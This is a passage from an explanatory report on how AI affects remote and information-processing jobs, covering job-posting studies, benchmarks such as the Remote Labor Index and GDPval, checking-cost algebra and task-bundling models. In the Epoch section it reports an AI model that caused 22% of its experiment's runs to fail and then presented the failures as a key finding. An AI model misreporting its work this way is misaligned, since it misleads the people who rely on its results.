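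Much therefore depends on whether firms can reuse what they built for remote work, and Schubert has two kinds of evidence that they can. Remote hiring led firms to recruit more computer specialists, people with data skills and managers, and firms exposed to AI were more likely to adopt it if they had such staff. He also used a language model to classify what companies told investors on earnings calls. In the calls that showed a company adopting generative AI, 44% of companies cited existing data infrastructure as a help and 29% cited existing cloud systems. Data infrastructure had also come up in more than a quarter of the discussions of investment in remote work. Executives have reasons to present past spending as far-sighted, but the overlap fits the idea that the digital systems behind remote work make AI cheaper to introduce.

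The model is harder to refute than it looks because both good and bad experiences with remote work can strengthen the effect. A firm with strong technical skills can reuse more, and a firm whose remote teams coordinate badly has more to gain from automation.

### Mentions of AI are not lost jobs

Schubert's measure counts an advertisement for a writer who can use ChatGPT the same way as one for an engineer who will build a system to replace writers. In the year to September 2024, 6% of postings for technical writers mentioned generative AI, as did 16% of the remote ones. Because postings cover only jobs that firms want to fill, these figures can't show how many other writers the same firms no longer needed. The measure also misses employees who use AI without their employer making it part of the job.

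An earlier draft came closer to measuring a loss. It estimated that after ChatGPT's release, remote postings fell by about 19% at firms with many susceptible jobs and changed little elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*. The August 2026 version does not include that estimate. Even if the estimate holds, remote postings could have fallen because firms wanted the same people back in the office.

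The postings also end in September 2024, before AI agents that could carry out long tasks were widely used. Deming notes that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024, and he considers the release of the coding agent Claude Code in May 2025 a better dividing line than the release of ChatGPT. The effect could have grown since September 2024, because agents work through the same files and applications as remote staff. It could also have shrunk, if firms can now buy AI tools that need little in-house infrastructure. Newer data could help settle this. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) classifies nearly 600 million postings from five countries, running from 2019 to 2026.

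### Why Japanese data point to complements

The Japanese study that Gallacher contrasted with his own results seems to contradict the idea that remote workers are easier to replace. In *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?* (working paper 2023, published in *The World Economy* in 2024), Baldwin and Okubo found preliminary evidence that remote work and software automation are complements, in the sense that employers use the two together. This is different from AI raising the value of a worker's remaining tasks.

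The economists used seven surveys of about 10,000 workers each, conducted from March 2020 to June 2022, which asked about 16 kinds of software used at work. Occupations where software for remote work, such as video calls and file sharing, spread fastest also tended to see faster growth in software that automates office tasks, such as robotic process automation, which copies what a clerk does on a screen. Software for managing staff, such as attendance systems, showed no relation or a slightly negative one. In September 2021, occupations where more workers expected to work remotely also had more workers who expected AI or robots to assist or replace them, with a correlation of 0.86.

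Remote work and automation spread together in both Japan and the United States. The findings differ on what happens to the workers, and the Japanese surveys can't settle this because they don't count people whom software replaced. If an office of ten remote clerks bought new software and kept six of them, all six would work remotely and use the software. A survey of the office would then suggest that remote work and automation are complements, although four people had lost their jobs. Baldwin and Okubo raise this possibility themselves.

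The surveys also ended before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic had made many firms buy software of all kinds at once. Video calls and file sharing are common even among people who sit in the same office. The comparison, unlike Schubert's, did not adjust for the size or type of employer.

Baldwin and Okubo also found no clear relation between how easily US occupations could be done remotely and how easily software could automate them. They measured automation risk with Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores, which put journalists and software engineers at low risk. Newer ratings of AI exposure, by contrast, correlate closely with remote work.

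Baldwin and Okubo call their evidence weak in *Software automation and teleworkers as complements and substitutes* (2024), a shorter account of the work. They expect that whether software replaces remote workers or complements them will depend on the occupation. Call centres are their clearest case of replacement. Early in the pandemic, Otsego County in New York used an IBM chatbot to answer a surge of routine questions while cutting its staff by half. Translation software can have the opposite effect, because it lets people who don't speak English well take on remote work for English-speaking employers.

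## How much remote work can AI now finish without a person?

The best AI agent now completes about 41% of one set of real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept, up from 2.5% a year earlier. An *agent* is an AI system that works through many steps on its own, such as opening files and running software. People judged the agents' finished work, which is more direct evidence than exposure scores or job advertisements. But someone still has to spend time checking which projects meet the standard.

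### What the Remote Labor Index contains

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The team, from the research organization Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the job, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

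In one project, a client wanted to redesign an apartment and supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The job was to deliver three bathroom designs with at least three rendered views of each, six furniture layouts, plans for the lighting, electrics and floors, and a clean technical drawing. Other jobs were to make a browser game, five product animations for a pair of earbuds, or an interactive map of happiness around the world.

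Three people independently compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each marks the agent's work as worse (a reasonable client would refuse it), as good (the client would accept it), or better. The majority decides, and either of the last two marks counts as a success. The professional's work sets the standard, so the agent may leave out minor things that the professional also left out.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would still have agreed on about 95% of them. The team's own audit is better evidence. They rechecked every success and found no wrongly failed projects among 50 chosen at random. At that time, failures were easy to spot and a judgement took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall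 as the work improved, so recent scores are probably less precise than the first ones.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The November 2026 figure comes from Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Best agent | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
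| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 successes to 99.

Some of the increase reflects the extra time, software and money given to the agents, and the addition of a second agent to check their work. In 2025 a session lasted an hour by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The second agent opened the files and compared them with the brief, and the first kept revising until the second approved the work or the budget ran out.

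Most of the increase still seems to come from better models. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) thought the first tests had understated what models could do, but noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the team added software and extended the time limit. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which also had the critic and the longer sessions, scored 6.3% and 8.3%.

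The 41.3% is also the result for a single model. In Anthropic's comparison, its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each finished about 21% of projects, so an employer using either would get roughly half as many usable ones.

The index counts a $50 project and a $5,000 project equally. In 2025 Manus finished 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value because most were cheap. If that pattern has lasted, a 41% completion rate represents less than 41% of the total value.

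### Which projects still fail

The early successes were in audio editing, advertisements and logos, written reports, and code for interactive charts. In 2025 judges marked 46% of deliveries as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, with some marked as both. One agent supplied 8 seconds of video when the client wanted 8 minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan did not match the client's sketch.

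Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to agents' inability to check their own work. An agent can check code by running it and reading any error messages, but to check an animation it has to watch the video, and to check a building design it has to view the 3D model from several sides. Agents did these visual checks badly.

By July 2026 the faults were harder to see. Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked convincing, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. For the apartment, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom instead of showing the 3D model, which was malformed.

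In July, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a professional had needed for a project. Agents still could not transcribe music or playtest a fast game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish some digital art and coding that takes people hours. The kind of work matters more than its size, which also makes it less likely that successes are still concentrated in low-priced projects.

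Fable 5.2 probably avoids some of these failures, since Anthropic describes it as its best model for 3D design, animation and educational video. It still fails on 59% of projects, most likely those whose quality a person has to judge by looking, listening or playing.

### Why a good document is not a finished project

In February 2026, the best score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work.

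Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and take a professional about seven hours on average. A sales representative might prepare a quote for medical equipment, or a supervisor at a detective agency might compile a report on an insurance claim.

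Experts in the same occupation then compare a model's deliverable with a human's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. They can sometimes tell anyway, because models have recognizable styles and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of the time and tied 14%. Models have improved considerably since then, so today's figure is probably higher.

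Much of the gap between 74% and 4% came from the type of work tested. GDPval is mostly research and writing, which models do well, while the Remote Labor Index is mostly design, video and other visual work.

A project also has many parts, and all of them have to be right. If the apartment project had only five parts, and an agent had an independent 74% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only 22% of the time ($0.74^5$). Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built the AA-Briefcase test from projects that take several weeks and whose information is scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria of any model tested, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

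The two tests also measure different things. An expert may prefer a model's report to a colleague's even if a client would pay for neither. A report that loses the comparison may still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, and about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

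### What the tests leave out

Both tests give the agent a complete brief, but in an office, working out what the client wants can be a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

The Remote Labor Index agents had one attempt and were instructed, "Do not ask any questions." The index excluded work that depends on dealing with a client or a team, such as customer service, coaching and project management. Neither test measures what happens when a client sees a first draft and changes the request, for example by deciding to move the shower in a bathroom design.

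The index also excludes work on a client's live systems. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* partly fills that gap. Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, sets up a small simulated company with customer records, e-mails and spreadsheets. It gives the agent a routine request and grades only the resulting data, not the agent's message that the job is done. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on human resources tasks, 43%. Overall, Anthropic lists 51% for Fable 5.2 and 54% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Even with access to every system they need, agents therefore fail about half the tasks on this test.

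The judges did not follow the work after delivery. The index leaves out projects whose quality only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's search ranking, and a judge can't tell whether an electrician can follow the apartment's wiring plan. If the plan is wrong, the client can call the freelancer back or refuse them further work.

Some exclusions make AI look less capable than it is. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing and related categories because models could already do many of those projects. The 41% is therefore not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do, and it is probably too low for a copywriter and too high for a project manager. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

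### One employer that tested its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that labelled tasks as remote or not, tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the results by the standards the group sets for its employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which could have misled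 a reader who didn't check the set-up.

A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither of those newer models met the employee standard, nor did four others.

The result is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops the tasks AI can do will always understate how much of the job it can finish. Epoch is also a single small employer with unusually demanding work, so its results are a poor guide to how often an insurer or a call centre could use an agent's work unchanged. They suggest, though, that firms will hand over well-defined tasks first.

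### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a professional needs 10 hours for a project, and an agent finishes 41% of such projects. The professional checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. With $H$ for the hours the project takes by hand, $R$ for the hours of checking and $p$ for the agent's success rate, the average human time per project is

$$R + (1-p)H$$

Using the agent saves labour only if this is less than $H$, which simplifies to $R < pH$. Here, checking must take less than 4.1 hours, or 41% of the time doing the work would take.

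| Checking | Redoing failures, on average | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 6.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 2.7 hours | 5.9 hours | 8.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 4.1 hours | 5.9 hours | 10 hours | 0 |
| 6 hours | 5.9 hours | 11.9 hours | −1.9 hours |

The second row uses the review time from GDPval, where experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable that took 404 minutes to produce, or 27% of the time. At that rate, an agent with a 41% success rate saves only 14% of the labour. Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula but added a few minutes for the model's running time. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would have made the average task take an hour longer.

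The judges of the Remote Labor Index needed only 11.4 minutes to check a project, but they had the professional's finished version beside them and could stop at the first serious fault. A real client has no such version, and the faults are getting harder to spot. Software can't yet take over the checking, which requires judgement. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

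The formula is too pessimistic in two ways. Failed work may be worth repairing, and if repairs take half as long as starting again, checking the 10-hour project could take up to about 7 hours before the saving disappeared. Employers also check people's work, so the formula should count only the extra checking that the agent's work needs.

This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the checker catches every fault. If one failure in ten got through, about six of every 100 projects would reach the client with a serious fault. At GDPval's checking rate, the whole saving would disappear if each of those faults caused the firm more than about 34 hours of extra work, a little over three times the length of the original project. A fault in an advertisement is unlikely to cause that much work, but one in a wiring plan or a contract easily could.

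Even where an agent saves labour, it may not save money. If it spent the full $150 that the July tests allowed Fable 5, it would spend more than the expected value of its work on a project at the median price of $200, since a 41% chance of finishing that project is worth $82, before the cost of checking the result. At the average price of $633, the same chance would be worth about $260.

These figures assume that the employer can't tell beforehand which projects will succeed. An employer who knows that an agent gets 90% of one kind of work right, as Epoch roughly does with simple charts, can give it only that kind. With the same 2.7 hours of checking, the saving on a 10-hour project would rise from 1.4 hours to 6.3.

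## Which parts of information-processing work still depend on human judgement?

People still decide what the work is for, know things about a firm or client that nobody has written down, and are legally responsible for the result. They also judge whether the work is good, although AI is taking over part of that. Any of these can be a reason to keep a person in a job that scores high on AI exposure, but the employer may need fewer people than before.

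There is a strong case that information-processing jobs will survive. Exposure scores count tasks, but a client who hires an accountant pays for accounts that will stand up to scrutiny and for someone to be accountable if they don't. Even if software fills in every spreadsheet, the accountant still has to apply the law to this client, sign the audit that a bank will rely on, and carry the legal risk. Lower prices may bring in more clients, and extra output may create more decisions and co-ordination, a possibility that The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) raises.

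The economist Luis Garicano makes this case in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth through 2034, compared with a 6% fall for bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions and reconcile ledgers. Most of the record predates capable AI agents, so it doesn't show that accountants are safe. The contrast with the clerks is more informative, because the two occupations work on the same accounts.

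### Four things that people call judgement

A department head has to choose between competing goals. Marketing wants more advertising, the engineers want more computing time, the lawyers want extra checks, and the budget can't cover everything. AI can forecast the result of each option, but a person has to decide which requests to turn down. Economists call the authority to settle matters that no contract or procedure covers *residual decision rights*. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarizes Garicano's reasons why AI can't yet hold this authority, which have little to do with intelligence. People share sensitive information only with someone they trust, someone must be held accountable when a decision does harm, and people who can't judge the outcome judge whether the process was fair.

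A radiologist who checks an AI reading of a scan has to judge whether it is right, and even a qualified person can fail at this. *Does AI crowd out context*, a study from the business school INSEAD, compared radiologists' readings with a fully informed benchmark. Without AI, the patient's clinical history helped most in the cases where it had the most to add. When radiologists saw the AI's output, their readings moved further from the benchmark in those same cases. Some reduction in the history's value was reasonable, because a reader with more precise information about the image needs the history less. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as that would justify, and only the most skilled radiologists avoided the loss. An employer can therefore keep a person to check the AI and still lose much of that person's judgement.

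A management consultant needs knowledge that nobody has written down. In Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), Garicano contrasts a consultant who only produces slides, and is exposed to AI, with one who spends half her time reading the room, building relationships and dealing with office politics. Some of this knowledge is unwritten only because nobody had a reason to record it, and chat logs and meeting transcripts now capture part of it. But people also keep things unwritten on purpose, and recording more meetings won't capture those. A sales manager won't state in an e-mail the lowest price she would accept, because it would weaken her position if the buyer found out.

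Court reporters are legally responsible for their transcripts. On some measures they are among the five occupations most exposed to AI, but most jurisdictions require a person to certify each record (Richmond 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI). This legal protection depends less on what AI can do than the other three protections do, but a change in the law could remove it.

### How automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable

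David Autor argued in 2015 that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable, in a passage quoted by *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). He was applying the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, in which one bad step ruins the whole product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

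Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a single job this way. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the algebra. A job has $n$ tasks, and its output is the quality of each task multiplied together. The quality of a task that a person does is $a$ times the hours spent on it, and the person has $h$ hours in total. If software does $k$ of the tasks at quality $\theta$, and the person divides the freed time equally among the others, output is

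$$Y_k = \theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose a consultant divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks: collecting data, making slides, working out a recommendation, and persuading the client. If $a$ is 0.5, each task has a quality of 1, and output is 1. If software then takes over the data and the slides at the same quality, the consultant can spend four hours on each of the other two tasks. The quality of each doubles to 2, and output becomes 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the software were only half as good as the consultant, output would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, the same as before.

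Half of the consultant's tasks are exposed to AI, so a simple exposure score would be 50%, but it would not show that the consultant's output could quadruple. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when a job's tasks depend on one another.

The table extends the example to software of different quality.

| Tasks automated | Output, software quality 0.5 | Output, software quality 1 | Output, software quality 5 |
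|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1 | 625 |

At a software quality of 1, replacing the consultant entirely would cut output from 4 to 1, so the firm has good reason to keep the consultant. At a quality of 5, the firm does best without the consultant, who reaches a quality of only 4 even after spending the whole day on a single task. The model therefore predicts that workers become more valuable as AI improves, until AI outperforms them at their last remaining task. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible.

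The gain also depends on whether extra time improves the work. If the consultant needs only two hours to persuade a client, spending four would leave output per project at 1, and the firm could handle the same projects with half the consultants.

A firm may give AI a step that a person does better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study work done in a fixed sequence of steps, where AI can run a "chain" of neighbouring steps and leave a person to check the end. Suppose the consultant is better than software at choosing which figures to show, a step between collecting the data and making the slides. To make that choice, the consultant would have to stop the software, read what it had collected and hand the work back, so the firm may accept a slightly worse choice from the software. They find that existing use fits this prediction, since AI is more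 likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. People are therefore more likely to keep making the judgements at the beginning or end of a process than those in the middle.

### When an employer can split a job

Gans and Goldfarb ask what happens to the rest of a job once software takes over some tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask whether the employer can separate those tasks from the job. In their model of a two-task job, AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone while the person does the other. If separating the tasks is cheap, the job is a *weak bundle*. AI takes over one task and the person's role narrows, which reduces employment if lower prices don't bring in enough extra demand. If separating them is expensive, the job is a *strong bundle*, and AI improves the work without removing the person.

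Garicano gives three reasons why tasks can be hard to separate:

- Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may reveal a much harder problem with the account, and switching between AI and a person in mid-call is expensive.
- One task can teach the worker something that helps with another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
- Nobody can tell who caused a bad result. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, the bank or regulator wants somebody to hold responsible.

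Travel agents' work was a weak bundle of tasks. Online booking separated the search for flights and hotels from the agent's advice, and employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved into luxury and personalized travel, where their judgement is still needed. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano sees this as a gain for those who stayed, but a reader of Silicon Continent objected that the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents left.

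Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but they earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The article also reports that diagnosis takes a minority of their time, that AI tools perform worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, and that regulators and insurers are reluctant to approve or cover fully autonomous ones. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, objects that US law prevents patients from replacing a radiologist with AI, which is not true of most professions. This is a fair objection, because radiology's strong legal protection makes it impossible to tell from this example how well a strong bundle alone would protect workers.

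A job can also change a great deal while keeping the same title. A University of Hong Kong case study (HKU, 2026) found that the Chinese health-check company iKang still needed radiologists, but AI changed the kind it needed.

The bigger weakness in Garicano's argument is that the cost of separating tasks can fall. Employers decide which tasks to combine in a job by weighing the gains from specialization against the cost of co-ordination. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) traces this trade-off through earlier economic theory. Remote work has already lowered the cost of co-ordination in some offices, as in the insurance team that splits each claim into written parts. AI that remembers a customer's history could lower it further by making it easier to pass a call between software and a person. Garicano himself considers this kind of separation a greater threat to workers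 than the automation of any single task.

### Rating a tax return step by step

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, measure how much of each task still favours a person. They had a language model split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate how much of the task's time each one takes. Three language models then rated every subtask on three questions:

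- What percentage of the time could AI save? ($A$)
- Could AI complete the subtask alone, to a professional standard? ($B$)
- Does a person keep an advantage? ($C$)

A person can keep the advantage for four reasons: the subtask needs physical presence, it depends on a human relationship, an institution requires or expects a person, or it takes expert judgement that nobody can reduce to rules. The economists average the ratings over the task's time and combine them into an exposure score from 0 to 100:

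$$E = \frac{A + B + (100 - C)}{3}$$

They repeated this for four stages of AI: the machine learning that came before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in many steps before answering), and agents. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the following ratings for preparing a tax return.

| Subtask | Share of time | Time agents could save | Could agents do it alone? | Person has the advantage over chatbots | Person has the advantage over agents |
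|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enter the data | 20% | 70% | Yes | No | No |
| Review the return | 15% | 65% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Talk to the client | 12% | 30% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorize the return | 8% | 35% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole task | 100% | 55.1% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

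The score was (55.1 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 71.7 for agents, 42.7 for reasoning models and 19.2 for chatbots. Averaged across the three language models, the score for agents was 69.2.

By these ratings, tax preparers keep the client relationship and responsibility for the return but lose the expert work. Their advantage over AI in computing the tax and reviewing the return disappeared when reasoning models arrived, before agents could do either subtask alone.

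The ratings that favour a person for the client conversation and the authorization are weaker evidence than they look, because they follow almost directly from the instructions. Dominski and colleagues gave the raters a written description of each stage, and in the one for agents they wrote that agents "Cannot build trust, empathy, or interpersonal rapport" and can't replace work that requires a licence or legal authority. The rating for reviewing the return may be too generous to AI, since agents in the Remote Labor Index often failed to notice faults in their own work.

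Splitting a task into subtasks also affects the score. All three models gave lower average scores for exposure to agents when they rated whole tasks, and Claude's average was 33 instead of 47. This may be because a list of subtasks leaves out the cost of separating them, which Garicano and colleagues consider decisive.

Across all O\*NET tasks, subtasks that consist mainly of decision and judgement take up 6.1% of the time. That figure covers only cases where the decision is itself the product, such as approving a loan, so it leaves out the judgement involved in writing or analysis. Judgement can also be essential even when it takes little time. In the consultant example, a bad recommendation spoils good slides.

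### How OpenAI sorts jobs

Richmond's framework for OpenAI sorts about 900 occupations using three questions. Can AI do much of the work? If so, would using AI reduce the number of workers needed? If so, could the work continue with much less human involvement?

| Group | Share of US jobs | How a job gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Less immediate change | 46% | AI can't yet do much of the work |
| Growth with AI | 12% | Lower costs bring in enough extra demand |
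| Reorganization | 24% | Fewer workers needed, but people remain essential |
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Fewer workers needed, and people are not essential |

In this framework, a person is necessary if the job requires physical action, if it depends on trust, care or teaching, or if somebody has to hold a licence or take responsibility. Expert judgement counts only when responsibility comes with it, so the framework is stricter than Dominski and colleagues' ratings. It also leaves out customers' preferences, so a customer service agent isn't necessary just because many people would rather talk to a human. Richmond used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify the occupations.

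AI would reduce the need for workers in the last two groups, which together account for 42% of jobs. More than half of those jobs are in occupations where people remain essential. A lawyer may still have to represent the client, but firms will employ fewer lawyers if each one can handle many more cases and lower prices attract few new clients.

These shares are rough, and Richmond states that they are not forecasts of job losses. A language model estimated how strongly demand would respond to lower prices, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see the effects of its products. Unemployment had also not risen more in the group at higher automation risk. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in that group and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change.

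### Fewer people, who could work from anywhere

Most judgement requires a person but not a particular location. Of the reasons that Dominski and colleagues give for a person to keep the advantage, only physical presence always requires someone to be on site. The tax preparer's two remaining subtasks are a conversation, which can happen by video, and an authorization, which can be sent electronically. Work that depends on judgement can therefore still be done remotely, and an employer can hire someone in another city to do it. Offshoring is harder where the law requires a local licence, but unlicensed expert work doesn't face that barrier. Unwritten knowledge is a partial exception, because a consultant may have to walk around a factory to learn why its manager resists a new process.

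The number of tax preparers may fall sharply. Based on the tax-return ratings, AI would save 55% of the time, so one preparer could handle a little over twice as many returns. If agents did the first four subtasks alone and saved the stated time on the last two, the preparer would need only 13.6% of the original time and could handle about seven times as many. Some people who now prepare their own returns might pay for help, but demand is unlikely to grow that much because the law largely determines who files.

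In other work, demand may grow enough to keep workers employed. Suppose output per worker quadruples, as in the consultant example, and the price falls to a quarter. The effect on jobs depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in the quantity sold for each 1% change in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, the firm sells twice as much and needs half as many workers, while at 1.5 it sells eight times as much and needs twice as many. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. If that 10% takes no more time than before, keeping everyone in work would require ten times as much demand.

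The remaining work may also go to different people. Gans gives the example of software that takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping and leaves the exceptions and client contact. Fewer people qualify for the remaining tasks, so pay can rise while employment falls. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), he shows that a strong bundle of tasks can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to supply it with work.

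Senior jobs may not stay safe either. In Forked Lightning, David Deming describes the claim that AI can replace junior workers but not senior management as a "just-so" argument. He thinks that if AI reaches strong general intelligence, the pressure on junior staff will eventually reach senior staff. The change in the tax-return ratings is consistent with this, because the expert work moved from the person to AI within two stages.

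Deming's argument is strongest for expert judgement, which improves with the technology, and weakest for responsibility, which depends on rules. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire legal standing, but points out that the registries, licences and courts that let people hold authority took centuries to build. Some of those rules could change much faster. Even if they don't, a law that requires a person to sign a tax return doesn't necessarily limit how many returns they can sign in a day.

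## How well protected is work that needs a physical presence?

Physical work is well protected from automation where every job is different, as in plumbing, and poorly protected where workers repeat the same movement in the same place. Industrial robots were replacing factory workers decades before ChatGPT, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in 14 US cities. Robots improved more between August and November 2026 than in the whole year before, so a ranking of safe jobs from the summer may already be out of date.

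### Why movement has been harder to automate than reasoning

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers as well as an adult, but that it was hard or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it ...". People now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so a person can pick up a cup without noticing any effort or being able to describe how. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and is difficult for people, but it needs less computation. Ma summarizes the paradox this way in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*.

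Data for training robots is also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet pipe. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and argued that robotics has nowhere near that much data. Robot makers have had to create their own. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how a person steers a robot through one task hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers train a model on the recordings. At 300 demonstrations of two minutes each, every new task would take ten hours of a person's time.

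Then there is the cost of the machine, which depends heavily on how many hours a year the owner can use it. Let $K$ be the purchase price, $L$ the years the robot lasts, $M$ the yearly upkeep, $H$ the hours of use per year and $v$ its speed compared with a person's. An hour's worth of human work then costs

$$c = \frac{K/L + M}{H \times v}$$

Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $20,000 of upkeep a year.

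| Where it works | Hours a year | Speed | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, two shifts | 4,000 | Same as a person | $10 |
| Factory, two shifts | 4,000 | One third | $30 |
| Plumber's van | 500 | Same as a person | $80 |
| Plumber's van | 500 | One third | $240 |

A robot could be worth its price in a factory but not in a van, even if it did the work equally well in both.

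Factories also avoid most of the variety that makes homes and building sites difficult for robots. A robot arm bolted to the floor can repeat one path because every car body arrives at the same spot. Houses that several owners have altered don't offer that consistency. But builders can move some of the work into factories. A factory can assemble a complete hotel bathroom, including the pipes, for a crane to lift into place, and plumbers then lose that work even if no robot can do it on site. The lamplighters in Frey and Osborne's example lost their jobs in much the same way, because engineers changed the lamps.

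### Production lines, driving, warehouses, plumbing and nursing

| Work | How much the setting varies | What a mistake can cost | Automation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
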